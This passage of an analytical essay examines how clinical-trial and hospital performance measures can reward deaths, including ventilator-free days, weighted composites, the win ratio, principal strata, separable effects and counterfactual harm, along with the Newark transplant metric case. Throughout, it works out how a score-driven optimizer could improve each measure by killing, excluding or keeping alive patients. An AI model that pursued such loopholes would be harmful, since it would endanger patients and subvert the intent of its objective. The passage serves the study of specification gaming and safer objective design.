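Kahan and colleagues give the example of a Covid-19 trial that measures how many days patients spend on a ventilator. Patients who die tend to spend fewer days on one. The table shows how this would affect the trial's result over 28 days.

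| What happens to the patient | Days on a ventilator | Days alive without a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers after 20 days on a ventilator | 20 | 8 |
| Dies on a ventilator after 10 days | 10 | 0 |
| Someone kills the patient on arrival | 0 | 0 |
| Is still on a ventilator after 28 days | 28 | 0 |

If a treatment is judged by days spent on a ventilator, where fewer is better, killing patients on arrival gives the best possible result. Kahan and colleagues suggest either assigning a poor value to anyone who dies or measuring days alive without a ventilator, where more is better.

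The second repair works for the same reason as averaging happiness over whole lives: it counts something good that death cuts short.

The measure doesn't protect everyone, though. Someone who needs a ventilator for all 28 days scores zero, the same as someone who dies on the first day, so the measure gives no reason to keep that patient alive. A death also lowers the score less as the deadline approaches. Killing a recovered patient with one day left lowers it by one day, and killing them after day 28 doesn't lower it at all.

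### Adding deaths to the count

With a yes-or-no harm, the simplest composite counts anyone who suffers the harm or dies of something else. Killing a person then adds 1 to the expected count and subtracts only $p_i$, just as it does when missing people are counted as harmed. In the 1,000-person example, killing the 100 high-risk people raises the expected count from 29 to 109.

The exception is a person who is certain to be harmed ($p_i=1$), because killing them does not change the score. An optimizer that could identify exactly which 29 people would suffer the harm could kill all of them and still score 29. If it also had to limit its use of resources, and killing them took slightly fewer resources than looking after them, that could be enough to favor killing them.

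Giving death a weight $w$ greater than 1 fixes this by making every killing raise the score, which is then

$$\text{score}=H+wD,$$

where $H$ is the number of people harmed and $D$ the number who die of something else.

Plans that cause deaths as a side effect of preventing harm are harder to handle. For example, a drug might halve everyone's risk but kill ten of the 1,000 people. With $w=1$, the expected score falls from 29 to about 24, so the optimizer uses the drug. In general, a plan that causes $k$ deaths and prevents $m$ harms lowers the score whenever $m>wk$. To set $w$, someone has to decide how many hospital stays or broken hips are as bad as a death.

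One could try to avoid the question by making $w$ so large that no plan could offset a single death by preventing other harms. For the 1,000 people, a weight of 29 would be enough, because there are only 29 expected harms to prevent. A million people with the same mix of risks would need a weight of 29,000. At that weight, the score would be little more than a count of deaths, and one chance death would obscure almost any effect the optimizer had on the harm it was supposed to reduce.

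Trial researchers have mostly avoided weights. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, attribute this to the difficulty of agreeing on weights and the complicated analysis that follows. Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints*, list seven weighted methods, only one of which has readily available software. The usual composite therefore sets $w=1$, which treats a death and a hospital stay as equally bad, although nobody defends that as a moral view.

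### Taking the death bonus out of hospital ratings

The US readmissions programme penalised hospitals for readmissions without counting deaths. This gave an advantage to hospitals where more patients died, which Glance, Li and Dick (2017) call the "death bonus" in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*. They tested how ratings would change without it, using 344,565 admissions for heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia at 204 hospitals in New York State between 2011 and 2013. They rated each hospital once on readmissions within seven days and once on a composite of death in hospital or readmission within seven days, adjusting both ratings for how ill patients were.

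They chose seven days instead of Medicare's thirty so that deaths and readmissions would be about equally common, as they are when both are counted over thirty days. Otherwise readmissions would have dominated the composite.

Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower for heart attacks (0.53) than for heart failure (0.72) or pneumonia (0.71). The table shows how hospitals' ratings differed between the two sets.

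| Rating on readmissions alone | Better than average on the composite | Average | Worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 23 | 130 | 11 |
| Worse than average | 0 | 5 | 19 |

About a fifth of the hospitals that looked average on readmissions (34 of 164) changed category. No hospital went from one extreme to the other.

Part of this reshuffling may have little to do with the death bonus. The composite placed 65 hospitals outside the average band, compared with 39 for readmissions alone. It also distinguished hospitals better, since differences between hospitals explained 3.2% of its variation but only 0.8% of the variation in readmissions. Some of the 34 may always have been unusual, but readmissions alone were too noisy a measure to show it. Glance and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that the composite reflects quality of care more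 accurately.

A more serious gap in the New York data was that they recorded deaths in hospital but not deaths after discharge. The dispute about the readmissions programme was mainly over patients who went home and died there. A patient who died at home on the third day would count as a success under both ratings. A death on the ward had benefited the hospital by keeping the patient out of the readmission denominator. The composite removes that benefit, but a death at home still improves the hospital's rating. Linking hospital data to death records would close the gap.

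### Ranking outcomes instead of adding them

Most trials with a composite endpoint measure the time until a patient's first bad event and ignore everything later. EMPEROR-Preserved tested the drug empagliflozin in 5,988 people with heart failure. Its composite endpoint was death from heart or circulatory disease or hospital admission for heart failure. Of the 463 deaths from heart or circulatory disease, 148 came after an admission, according to Pocock and colleagues, so the main analysis left them out. An optimizer scored this way would have no reason to keep a patient alive after the first such admission.

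In 1999 Finkelstein and Schoenfeld published a test that compares patients in pairs. It compares each pair on the most important outcome and uses the next outcome only if the first doesn't show which patient did better. The test shows whether one group did better but not by how much. *The win ratio* (Pocock, Ariti and colleagues, 2012) added a measure of the size of the difference, which is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better divided by the number in which the untreated patient did.

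The six invented patients below took part in a year-long trial. The ranking puts survival first and time out of hospital second.

| Patient | Treatment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | New drug | Died in month 1 |
| B | New drug | Stayed well |
| C | New drug | Entered hospital in month 4 and survived |
| D | Old drug | Entered hospital in month 2 and survived |
| E | Old drug | Entered hospital in month 6 and survived |
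| F | Old drug | Stayed well |

If the researchers count hospital admissions, the new drug looks better, with one against two. If they count patients with any bad event, the drugs tie at two each. To get the win ratio, they compare every patient on the new drug with every patient on the old one:

| | Against D | Against E | Against F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss (death) | Loss (death) | Loss (death) |
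| B | Win (hospital) | Win (hospital) | Tie |
| C | Win (later admission) | Loss (earlier admission) | Loss (hospital) |

The new drug has three wins and five losses, so the win ratio is $3/5=0.6$, which favours the old drug. The death that helped the new drug on the first measure now accounts for three of its losses.

Desirability of outcome ranking, which Scott Evans and colleagues proposed in 2015 for trials of antibiotics, uses similar comparisons. Researchers rank patients by their whole outcome, from best to worst, and calculate the chance that a random patient on the new drug ranks above a random patient on the old one, counting a tie as half. Here that chance is $(3+0.5)/9$, or 39%. A result of 50% would mean that neither drug was better.

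Rankings can include deaths that are left out when an analysis counts only each patient's first event. In PARTNER, a trial of a heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel, 61 of the 144 deaths followed a hospital stay, so they would not count as first events. Pocock and colleagues report a win ratio of 1.87, meaning the patient with the new valve won 65% of the pairs that had a winner.

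Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to set a weight for death in advance. Comparing pairs still implies a weight, and it can be zero. If patient A had entered hospital in month 1 and survived, A would still have lost to D, E and F, and the win ratio would still be 0.6. Killing a patient who would have lost to everyone in the other group anyway doesn't change the win ratio.

### How small benefits can outweigh deaths

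The win ratio puts survival before comfort when it compares two patients, but a treatment that kills some patients can still score well across a whole trial if it makes the rest more comfortable. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, all of whom would survive the trial and stay out of hospital on the old treatment. The new treatment kills five of the patients who receive it and makes the other 95 feel slightly better than anyone in the old group. When every patient in one group is compared with every patient in the other, the five lose all 500 of their comparisons and the 95 win all 9,500 of theirs, which gives the new treatment a win ratio of 19.

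No real trial is that lopsided, but the lowest tier often decides the result. TRILUMINATE tested a device that repairs a leaking heart valve in 350 patients. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, break down its pairs:

| Outcome, in order of importance | Wins for the device | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
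| Hospital stay for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
| Large improvement on a quality-of-life questionnaire | 6,516 | 2,128 |
| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The win ratio was 1.48. Without the questionnaire it would have been 0.88, slightly in favour of ordinary care. Feeling much better is a benefit, and for some patients it may matter more than avoiding a hospital stay. But patients knew whether they had received the device, which could have affected their answers.

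DAPA-MI is harder to defend. The trial compared the drug dapagliflozin with a placebo in 4,017 people who had had heart attacks. So few of them died or developed heart failure that the researchers replaced their original composite with a ranked list of seven outcomes, before they had seen which group was doing better. The lowest-ranked outcome was losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio clearly favored dapagliflozin, at 1.34, and weight loss contributed more to it than any other outcome. The original composite showed no effect. An optimizer scored on this ranking would find weight loss the easiest outcome to improve, and could cause it by making patients too sick to eat.

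Some trials require a minimum difference before they award a win, so that a trivial change in a questionnaire score can't decide a pair. This requirement would not have helped much in DAPA-MI, which already had its 5% threshold.

In the usual version, time to death has no such threshold. Ajufo and colleagues note that a treatment can win on survival if equal numbers of patients die in both groups but those on the treatment die a day later.

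Benefits of the same size can also hide serious harms. In CLEAR, a trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid, the composite outcome strongly favored the drug because patients taking it had fewer heart attacks and fewer operations to open arteries. Deaths from heart and circulatory disease were slightly more common on the drug, though this small excess could easily be due to chance. The estrogen trial is a clearer example, because total deaths were equal in the two groups, which hides any exchange of one cause of death for another.

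Benefits and harms can also cancel out between people. RELIEVE-HF tested a small shunt between two chambers of the heart in 508 patients, and the overall win ratio showed no clear effect. Among patients whose hearts still pumped fairly strongly, clinical events such as death and hospital admission were 1.68 times as frequent with the shunt as without it. Among the rest, they were 0.55 times as frequent. Subgroup results are often flukes, though a difference this large is unlikely to be one. The shunt may have harmed the first group, which was more than half of the patients, but the overall win ratio did not show this.

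Pocock and colleagues recommend publishing the results for each outcome next to the win ratio. They used those separate results to tell which outcomes drove the overall result of the DAPA-MI trial. Publishing them, like reporting estrogen's effect on other deaths, warns readers but doesn't change an optimizer's score.

### When one component is not really a harm

Researchers who use a composite outcome assume that all its parts are bad. In *Assessing the validity of post-discharge readmission and mortality as a composite outcome*, Ghosh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for newborn babies in Uganda, where readmission may mean that a family was able to reach a hospital in time. They followed 6,044 babies for six weeks after discharge from two hospitals. Thirty-five died and 241 were readmitted.

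Ghosh and colleagues then examined 206 characteristics of the babies, their mothers and their households. Of these, 125 were linked to death and readmission in opposite directions. Babies who lived more than an hour from the hospital had 1.4 times the rate of death and 0.28 times the rate of readmission.

The count of 125 is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 35 deaths, chance could have decided the direction of many of the links with death. If chance had decided all of them, about 103 of the 206 would still have gone in the opposite direction from the links with readmission. The figure of 1.4 for distant families has a confidence interval from 0.59 to 3.35, so living far away might be harmless or even protective. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few deaths for many of these comparisons. A few of the contrasts are clearer. Babies whose mothers had a urinary tract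 infection during pregnancy were readmitted more often and died less often, and neither result looks like chance. One possible reason is that mothers with a diagnosis already had better access to doctors.

The composite is still a poor objective despite the uncertainty about deaths, because readmissions outnumbered deaths by seven to one and it mostly tracked readmission. A program trained to predict it would probably rate babies in distant villages as low-risk, since few of them come back to the hospital. A hospital rewarded for lowering it could do so by making the journey harder for everyone. If that prevented 50 readmissions and caused ten deaths, an unweighted composite would show 40 fewer failures.

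The same composite outcome might work reasonably well in a richer country, where most families can reach a hospital. Whether an event belongs in the composite depends on what would have happened otherwise, and that can change once an optimizer starts acting on the score.

### Kept alive for the one-year figure

Counting death as a failure can also lead to a patient being kept alive in a condition that nobody has chosen. Darryl Young suffered brain damage and never woke up after receiving a new heart at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey in September 2018. At a staff meeting the following April, the director of the transplant programme said the team had to keep him alive until at least June 30, according to recordings described in ProPublica's *Audio shows hospital kept vegetative patient on life support*.

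The date mattered because federal regulators judged transplant programmes by the share of patients alive one year after surgery. A programme that fell too far below its expected figure could lose its Medicare funding. Six of the hospital's 38 heart transplant patients from 2018 had died within the year, a survival rate of 84.2%. Young's death would have lowered it to 81.6%, compared with a national figure of about 91.5%. June 30 was the date of the next official report, and the anniversary of Young's operation was in September.

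The director told staff not to raise the option of comfort care with Young's family until September. He called the plan "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", and argued that the team could save nobody if regulators closed the programme.

Young was still alive and in the hospital on the anniversary. He died in September 2022. Other patients' care also seems to have been timed around the one-year mark. In the recordings, a surgeon recalled a lung patient who stayed until day 366, went to a rehabilitation centre and died that day. Staff considered another patient well enough to go home, but according to his medical record he would remain "to hit his one year anniversary".

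The hospital said that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant. It later said that staff had kept Young's family informed, but ProPublica reported that federal inspectors found no evidence that doctors had told his next of kin about his poor prognosis.

Nobody at Newark had a reason to remove Young from the population at risk. His death would have counted against the team in the survival figure, as it would in a composite outcome, and the team responded by preventing it. The figure left out his condition, his family's wishes and everything after day 365. The robots in *With Folded Hands* exploit a similar omission.

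Kahan and colleagues describe a British trial of emergency bowel surgery whose main outcome was days alive and out of hospital. That measure would have removed the reward for keeping Young alive, because he spent the whole year in hospital and would have scored zero whether he lived or died. But it would also remove the reward for keeping alive a patient who was awake, could not leave hospital and very much wanted to live.

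It isn't clear how often doctors keep surgical patients alive to pass the 30-day mark. In *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, a study of the 30-day surgical death rate, Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019) looked for this in 1.7 million surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals. If it were happening, deaths should jump just after day 30, but no hospital had a significant increase between days 26–30 and days 31–35.

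The test for individual hospitals may have been unable to detect a jump in deaths around day 30. It appears to have compared five daily death rates with the next five, using only their rank order, so the smallest p-value it could produce was about 0.008. Qiu and colleagues required 0.00029 because they were testing so many hospitals. Their survival curve for all hospitals together is better evidence, and it shows no visible drop around day 30. They also cite an earlier study of bypass patients in two states that found no jump. These results count against a widespread practice, but they could easily miss one that affected only a few patients at one hospital.

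American transplant regulators have since changed their measures. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance metrics* describes two new ones, survival of the transplanted organ for the first 90 days and survival to one year among patients who survived those 90 days. A death on day 89 now counts in the first measure and a death on day 91 in the second, so a programme doing poorly on one measure could improve it by shifting a death to the other side of day 90. Deaths after the first year still count in neither measure.

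### People who never enter the count

ProPublica also reports that some transplant centres protected their survival rates by turning down patients who seemed too sick. Counting death as an outcome cannot help those patients, because it covers only people on the list.

Counting deaths as outcomes can even increase the gain from excluding people. Under a plain harm count, refusing to enrol someone lowers the expected score by $p_i$, that person's risk of the harm. If deaths also count, with weight $w$, refusing a person whose chance of dying from something else is $d_i$ lowers it by $p_i+wd_i$. Turning away a frail patient with a 5% risk of the harm and a 10% risk of another death lowers the score by 0.05 under the first measure and by 1.05 under the second if $w=10$. Raising $w$ to discourage killing therefore increases what an optimizer gains by refusing the people most likely to die.

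Starting the count earlier closes some of this gap. A transplant programme could be judged on outcomes for everyone doctors refer to it, and a maternity hospital on outcomes for every pregnancy it registers. The Ugandan study recorded 7,359 births, but its figures on deaths and readmissions cover only the 6,044 babies who went home alive without intensive care and whom researchers could follow for six weeks. That was reasonable for a study of what happens after discharge, but a hospital performance measure with the same limits would leave out babies who died on the ward.

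Kahan and colleagues give miscarriage as an example of an event that prevents a later measurement, in their case birth weight. Researchers can count a miscarriage as a bad outcome. But if a health service lowered infant deaths by persuading women with diabetes not to have children, there would be no pregnancies to count that way.

The health service could be judged on the number of healthy children instead. Preventing a birth would then lower its score, but persuading someone to have a child they did not want would raise it.

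## Comparing outcomes for a fixed set of people

Anyone who uses a composite endpoint has to decide how bad a death is compared with other harms. Statisticians can avoid that decision by leaving deaths out of the score and comparing treatments on the same set of people. A treatment then can't look better just because different people survived.

Some outcomes, such as quality of life, do not exist for people who have died. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) uses the quality-of-life questionnaire from SCORAD as an example. SCORAD compared one session of radiotherapy with several sessions over five days in patients whose cancer was compressing the spinal canal. By week eight, 40% of the single-session group and 38% of the other group had died, so their quality of life at that point was truncated by death. Data were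 missing only for the patients, about a quarter of the total, who were alive and had a quality of life that week but had no recorded answers.

Comparing only the survivors is misleading, as it was with hazards. *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which 75% of patients are vigorous and 25% are frail. Doctors can't easily tell them apart at the start. The new treatment's only effect is to harm the frail patients.

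For example, suppose the treated and untreated groups each have 750 vigorous patients and 250 frail ones, and the measured harm is disability after a year. Among those who live, 10% of vigorous patients and 70% of frail ones become disabled. Without the treatment, everyone lives and 250 patients (25%) become disabled. The treatment kills all the frail patients, and 75 of the 750 survivors (10%) become disabled. It appears to cut disability by 15 percentage points, although it has helped nobody.

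### The four principal strata

Principal strata group patients by whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it.

| Stratum | Alive with treatment | Alive without treatment | In the imaginary trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | Yes | Yes | The vigorous 75% |
| Protected | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Harmed | No | Yes | The frail 25% |
| Never-survivors | No | No | Nobody |

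A patient's stratum is the same whichever treatment the patient actually gets. Only always-survivors have a measurable outcome both ways, so statisticians compare treatments on them. Let $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ equal 1 if the patient would be alive with and without the treatment, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the patient's outcomes. The survivor average causal effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid S(1)=S(0)=1\right].$$

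In the imaginary trial this figure is zero, because 10% of the vigorous patients become disabled with or without the drug. Killing the frail patients would not change the figure, so an optimizer minimizing it would neither seek nor avoid their deaths. If another drug lowered disability among vigorous patients from 10% to 9% and killed every frail patient, the optimizer would choose that drug over no treatment.

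The set of people is also not fully fixed, because the treatment helps determine who belongs to it. Suppose a drug prevents disability in 100 of 1,000 patients and causes it in another 100, with no deaths. Its net effect on disability is zero. A second drug does the same, except that it kills the 100 patients the first drug would have disabled. It leaves 900 always-survivors and prevents 100 disabilities among them, an improvement of about 11 percentage points. An optimizer that can design the treatment can therefore improve this measure by killing people whose outcomes would otherwise make it worse.

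Deng, Han and Zhou (2024) point out in *Inference for Cumulative Incidences and Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* that the group generally shrinks as follow-up gets longer, because fewer people would survive to the end under both treatments.

Nobody can check who is in the group, because each patient gets only one of the treatments. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, conclude that effects on principal strata are not directly relevant to people deciding whom to treat. Estimating these effects also requires strong assumptions. *Chasing Shadows* (2024) warns that some assumptions in causal research look standard but are "essentially guaranteed to be incorrect", and that principal strata are especially prone to this problem.

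### Learning whom to treat

Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, turn the comparison of always-survivors into an objective for an optimizer. The optimizer chooses a policy, $\pi$, which gives each patient a probability of treatment based on recorded characteristics, $X$. If $Y$ is now 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the survivor average utility is

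$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[Y(\pi(X))\mid S(1)=S(0)=1\right].$$

They make two main assumptions. One is that the recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both who received treatment and how patients fared, which is automatically true in a randomised trial. The other, monotonicity, is that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

Monotonicity lets researchers calculate the size of each stratum. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients survive with treatment and 60 survive without it. Then 60 are always-survivors, 20 are protected and 20 are never-survivors. Everyone who survives untreated is an always-survivor, so researchers can observe that group's untreated outcomes directly. Suppose 36 of the 60, or 60%, do well without treatment.

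The 80 treated survivors are 60 always-survivors and 20 protected patients, and nobody can tell which is which. If 50 of the 80 do well, those 50 could be all 20 protected patients and 30 always-survivors, or they could all be always-survivors. The share of always-survivors who do well with treatment is therefore between 50% and 83%, so the treatment could make their results anywhere from 10 points worse to 23 points better. A larger study would not narrow this range.

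For patients with the same recorded characteristics, let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the chances of surviving with and without treatment, and $\mu_1$ the share of treated survivors who do well. The limits are

$$\max\left\{\frac{p_1\mu_1-p_1+p_0}{p_0},\,0\right\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left\{\frac{p_1\mu_1}{p_0},\,1\right\}.$$

Since nobody knows the true utility, Huang and Jiang compare each policy with a benchmark policy, $\varpi$. They choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss:

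$$\min_{\pi}\;\max\left\{V(\varpi)-V(\pi)\right\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(\pi)\ge B(\varpi).$$

The maximum is over every value that fits the data, and $B$ is the share of protected patients who survive.

Huang and Jiang include the survival constraint because a policy can have a high survivor average utility while causing deaths in other strata. Suppose the treatment in the example really made always-survivors' results 10 points worse. Maximising utility alone would then mean withholding it from everyone, and 20 in every 100 patients would die for lack of it without affecting the score.

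Minimising the worst-case loss makes the method cautious. In the example, treating either more or fewer people could make always-survivors' results worse, so the method would keep to the benchmark unless the survival constraint required a change.

It was similarly cautious when Huang and Jiang applied it to the hospital records of 1,429 severely ill patients with sepsis, 861 of whom had received mechanical ventilation. They counted an outcome as good if the patient's organ-failure score had not worsened after 48 hours. One benchmark gave each patient a 50% chance of ventilation. The learned policy kept that chance for 1,338 patients, assigned 54 to ventilation and assigned 37 to no ventilation. Across all the benchmarks, the estimated worst-case gain was 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

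One benchmark ventilated everybody and so already saved every protected patient. The constraint should therefore have stopped the optimizer from withdrawing ventilation from anyone, but the learned policy withheld it from 28 patients. Huang and Jiang explain that the policy slightly violated the survival constraint, which produced a gain that no policy obeying it could achieve. An optimizer can thus benefit from errors in a constraint as well as errors in a score.

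The study also counted patients with no recorded score at 48 hours as deaths. If a hospital used this definition to set targets, it could raise its measured survival rate by recording more scores.

Monotonicity assumes that the harmed stratum is empty, which is a serious problem when an optimizer might kill people. Survival rates of 80% and 60% are also consistent with 50 always-survivors, 30 protected patients, 10 harmed patients and 10 never-survivors. At these rates, the treatment could be killing as many as 20 of every 100 patients. Huang and Jiang say that monotonicity is plausible for treatments meant to improve survival but may fail for risky ones. We have no reason to assume it for a plan that an optimizer devised to improve a score.

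The constraint would still be useful if monotonicity were false, because its formula amounts to requiring that overall survival be no lower than under the benchmark. It would rule out a policy that killed more people than it saved, but would allow one that killed ten people and saved thirty.

### The outcome if nobody had died

Other methods keep deaths out of the score without using principal strata. The table shows several measures of disability in the trial with vigorous and frail patients.

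| Measure | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Disability among survivors | 25% | 10% |
| Disability among always-survivors | 10% | 10% |
| Disability if nobody had died | 25% | 25% |
| Disability if nobody had died, estimated from survivors | 25% | 10% |
| Disability if the treatment's lethal component were removed | 25% | 25% |
| Disability or death | 25% | 32.5% |

Under the hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened if nobody had died, which is the controlled direct effect again. Pham and colleagues describe ways statisticians could do this for SCORAD. One is multiple imputation, which uses the scores of similar patients who lived to fill in the scores that dead patients might have had. This again depends on exchangeability, which fails in the imaginary trial because nobody recorded frailty. Multiple imputation would assign the dead patients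 the vigorous patients' 10% risk of disability, so the treatment would look better because it killed them.

Deng and colleagues also show that there is more than one hypothetical world to choose from, such as one where nobody dies and one where treated patients die at the same rate as untreated patients. Suppose 10% of the patients who are still alive and unharmed suffer the measured harm each year. At the end of the first year, half of the unharmed patients in the treated group die, as do a fifth of those in the untreated group. Over two years, 14.5% of treated patients and 17.2% of untreated patients suffer the harm. If treated patients died at the untreated rate, both figures would be 17.2%, and if nobody died, both would be 19%.

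Both versions correctly show that the drug doesn't prevent the harm. But they assume that changing the number of deaths would leave the yearly risk of harm at 10%. That assumption would be wrong if the drug had killed the patients at highest risk.

### Splitting a treatment in two

Separable effects do not require anyone to imagine a world without death. In *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019), Stensrud and colleagues instead imagine splitting the treatment into a component that acts on the measured harm, $A_Y$, and a component that acts on death, $A_D$. The separable direct effect compares patients who get only the first component with patients who get neither:

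$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{a_Y=1,\,a_D=0}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Y^{a_Y=0,\,a_D=0}\right].$$

Janvin and colleagues use blood pressure drugs as an example. Some of these drugs widen the vessels that carry blood out of the kidney's filters, which can reduce kidney function. A modified drug might lower blood pressure without widening these vessels. Researchers could then ask how much of the rise in kidney injuries comes from the drugs' action on the kidney and how much occurs because patients live longer.

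The method assumes that both components together have the same effect as the original treatment, and that having neither is the same as the control. Even in a perfectly run randomised trial, researchers also have to adjust for anything that affects both the harm and death, such as frailty. The method's advantage over the hypothetical strategy is that a new trial can test the answer if someone makes the modified drug.

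When the outcome does not exist after death, statisticians can use a conditional version. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1,z_S)-Y(0,z_S)\mid S(z_S)=1\right],$$

where $z_S$ is the component that affects survival. When $z_S=0$, the group contains everyone who would survive without that component, including people whom the full treatment would kill. This fixes the problem with the drug that killed the 100 patients it would have disabled. Those patients are back in the comparison and count as disabled, so the drug's effect is zero again.

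The difficulty with an optimizer's plan is that someone has to decide how to split it into components. If a poison destroys the tumour and kills the patient by the same mechanism, there may be no sensible way to separate the two effects. Even when the split is clear, the score excludes the lethal component's effects, so causing deaths doesn't make the score worse.

### Harms per year of life

For harms that can happen repeatedly, such as hospital stays, Janvin and colleagues list several measures that Schmidli and colleagues had proposed. One is the while-alive rate mentioned earlier, whose formula is

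$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(\tau)]}{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,\tau)]}.$$

$N(\tau)$ is the number of harms a person suffers by the end of the study, $\tau$, and $T$ is the time of death. With complete follow-up, this measure needs no assumptions about what would have happened to the dead, but it does not keep the group the same.

If 750 vigorous patients each have one hospital stay a year and 250 frail patients each have four, the 1,000 untreated patients have 1,750 stays, or 1.75 per year of life. Killing the frail patients on the first day lowers the rate to 1. Another proposed measure adds deaths to the numerator, but the rate still falls, to 1.33, because each death counts once and prevents four stays. Each death would have to count as 2.25 stays to keep the rate from falling.

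*Handling missing values in patient-reported outcome data* recommends reporting average scores among people still alive together with the chance of surviving that long. Hernán and colleagues object more generally that "while alive" describes which data to use without defining the effect researchers want to measure. Pham and colleagues, for instance, give two "while alive" versions for SCORAD, one using the last score before death and the other using a patient's average score while alive.

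### The dispute among trial statisticians

Fleming and colleagues, who include three officials from the US drug regulator, argue against using most of these methods for a trial's main result. They object that the methods leave out information because of events after randomisation, so the groups may no longer be comparable. Most of their examples concern patients who stop taking a drug or start another.

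In the EXSCEL trial, which compared the diabetes drug exenatide with a placebo, patients who stopped taking their assigned treatment had about 5 to 10 times the rate of major heart problems over the next 30 days as patients who continued. Counting only what happened during treatment would have missed much of the harm. Fleming and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat analysis, with death as part of the outcome where appropriate.

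Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, reply with the usual objection that such an analysis measures only the effect of being assigned a drug. If a drug fails and patients recover after switching to another, their recovery counts in favour of the first drug. Keene and colleagues, who all work in or for the drug industry, add that the analysis also depends on assumptions when data are missing.

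Keene and colleagues also respond to examples in which a treatment only harms frail patients. They say that simply comparing the rates of events such as death in each group would prevent the wrong conclusion. That comparison would protect human readers from the mistake, but not an optimizer scored only on disability.

The two sides disagree more about how to handle stopping or changing treatment than about how to handle death. Keene and colleagues accept composite endpoints that include death and would use composites more widely, but they warn that the value researchers assign to a failure can strongly affect the result. In *A Causal Perspective on "Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies"*, Morris, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) also defend the hypothetical strategy when it matches the clinical question. They call for weighing an estimand's relevance against the assumptions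 it requires.

### Comparing people with what would have happened to them

Counting deaths does not distinguish between patients whom a treatment kills and patients whom it fails to save. Richens, Beard and Thompson propose a measure for AI systems that makes this distinction in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%.

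| Patients per 100 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by it | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by it, but would have survived without it | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without it | 20 | 10 |

These are the four principal strata again. The treatments would score the same on a composite that counts deaths, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 because it never harms a patient.

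Their measure compares each person's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, $\bar a$, such as no treatment. Let $U$ be the person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for them. If the system takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the counterfactual harm is

$$h=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The sum covers every outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced. Because the formula ignores cases where the person is better off than under the default, benefits to some people can't cancel harms to others. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

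Richens and colleagues then subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$, so Treatment 1 scores higher for any positive $\lambda$.

They also applied the measure to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, counting a patient as harmed if their symptoms would have improved more without the drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%.

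One of their theorems covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as a composite endpoint does. If people care enough about outcomes and the system has at least two alternatives to the default, some change in the environment will make a needlessly harmful action score best on that objective. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well and cause less harm. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely.

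This measure is hard to use with real data because it requires knowing what would have happened to people otherwise. In a trial, 80% of patients would survive with either treatment and 50% would survive without treatment. Given those rates, the share of patients who are killed by a treatment but would have survived without it could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Richens and colleagues assume that the system has a correct causal model and discuss upper limits on harm for cases where it does not. In this example, an upper limit based only on survival rates would be 20% for both treatments, so it would not favour Treatment 1.

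The measure also depends on what the utility includes. If the utility records only whether someone develops cancer, killing a person who was about to develop it counts as a benefit. In the example of 1,000 people, killing only the 29 who would suffer the harm would produce 29 benefits and no counterfactual harm. The designer therefore has to include death in the utility before using the measure.

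Even then, the measure leaves out some killings. Treatment 2 kills 20 people in every 100, but ten of them would have died of the disease anyway, so the measure counts only the other ten. If the utility depends only on whether people are alive at the end of the year, killing someone in January who would have died in November also adds no harm. Including length of life in the utility would fix this.

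### Blocking one route to a better score

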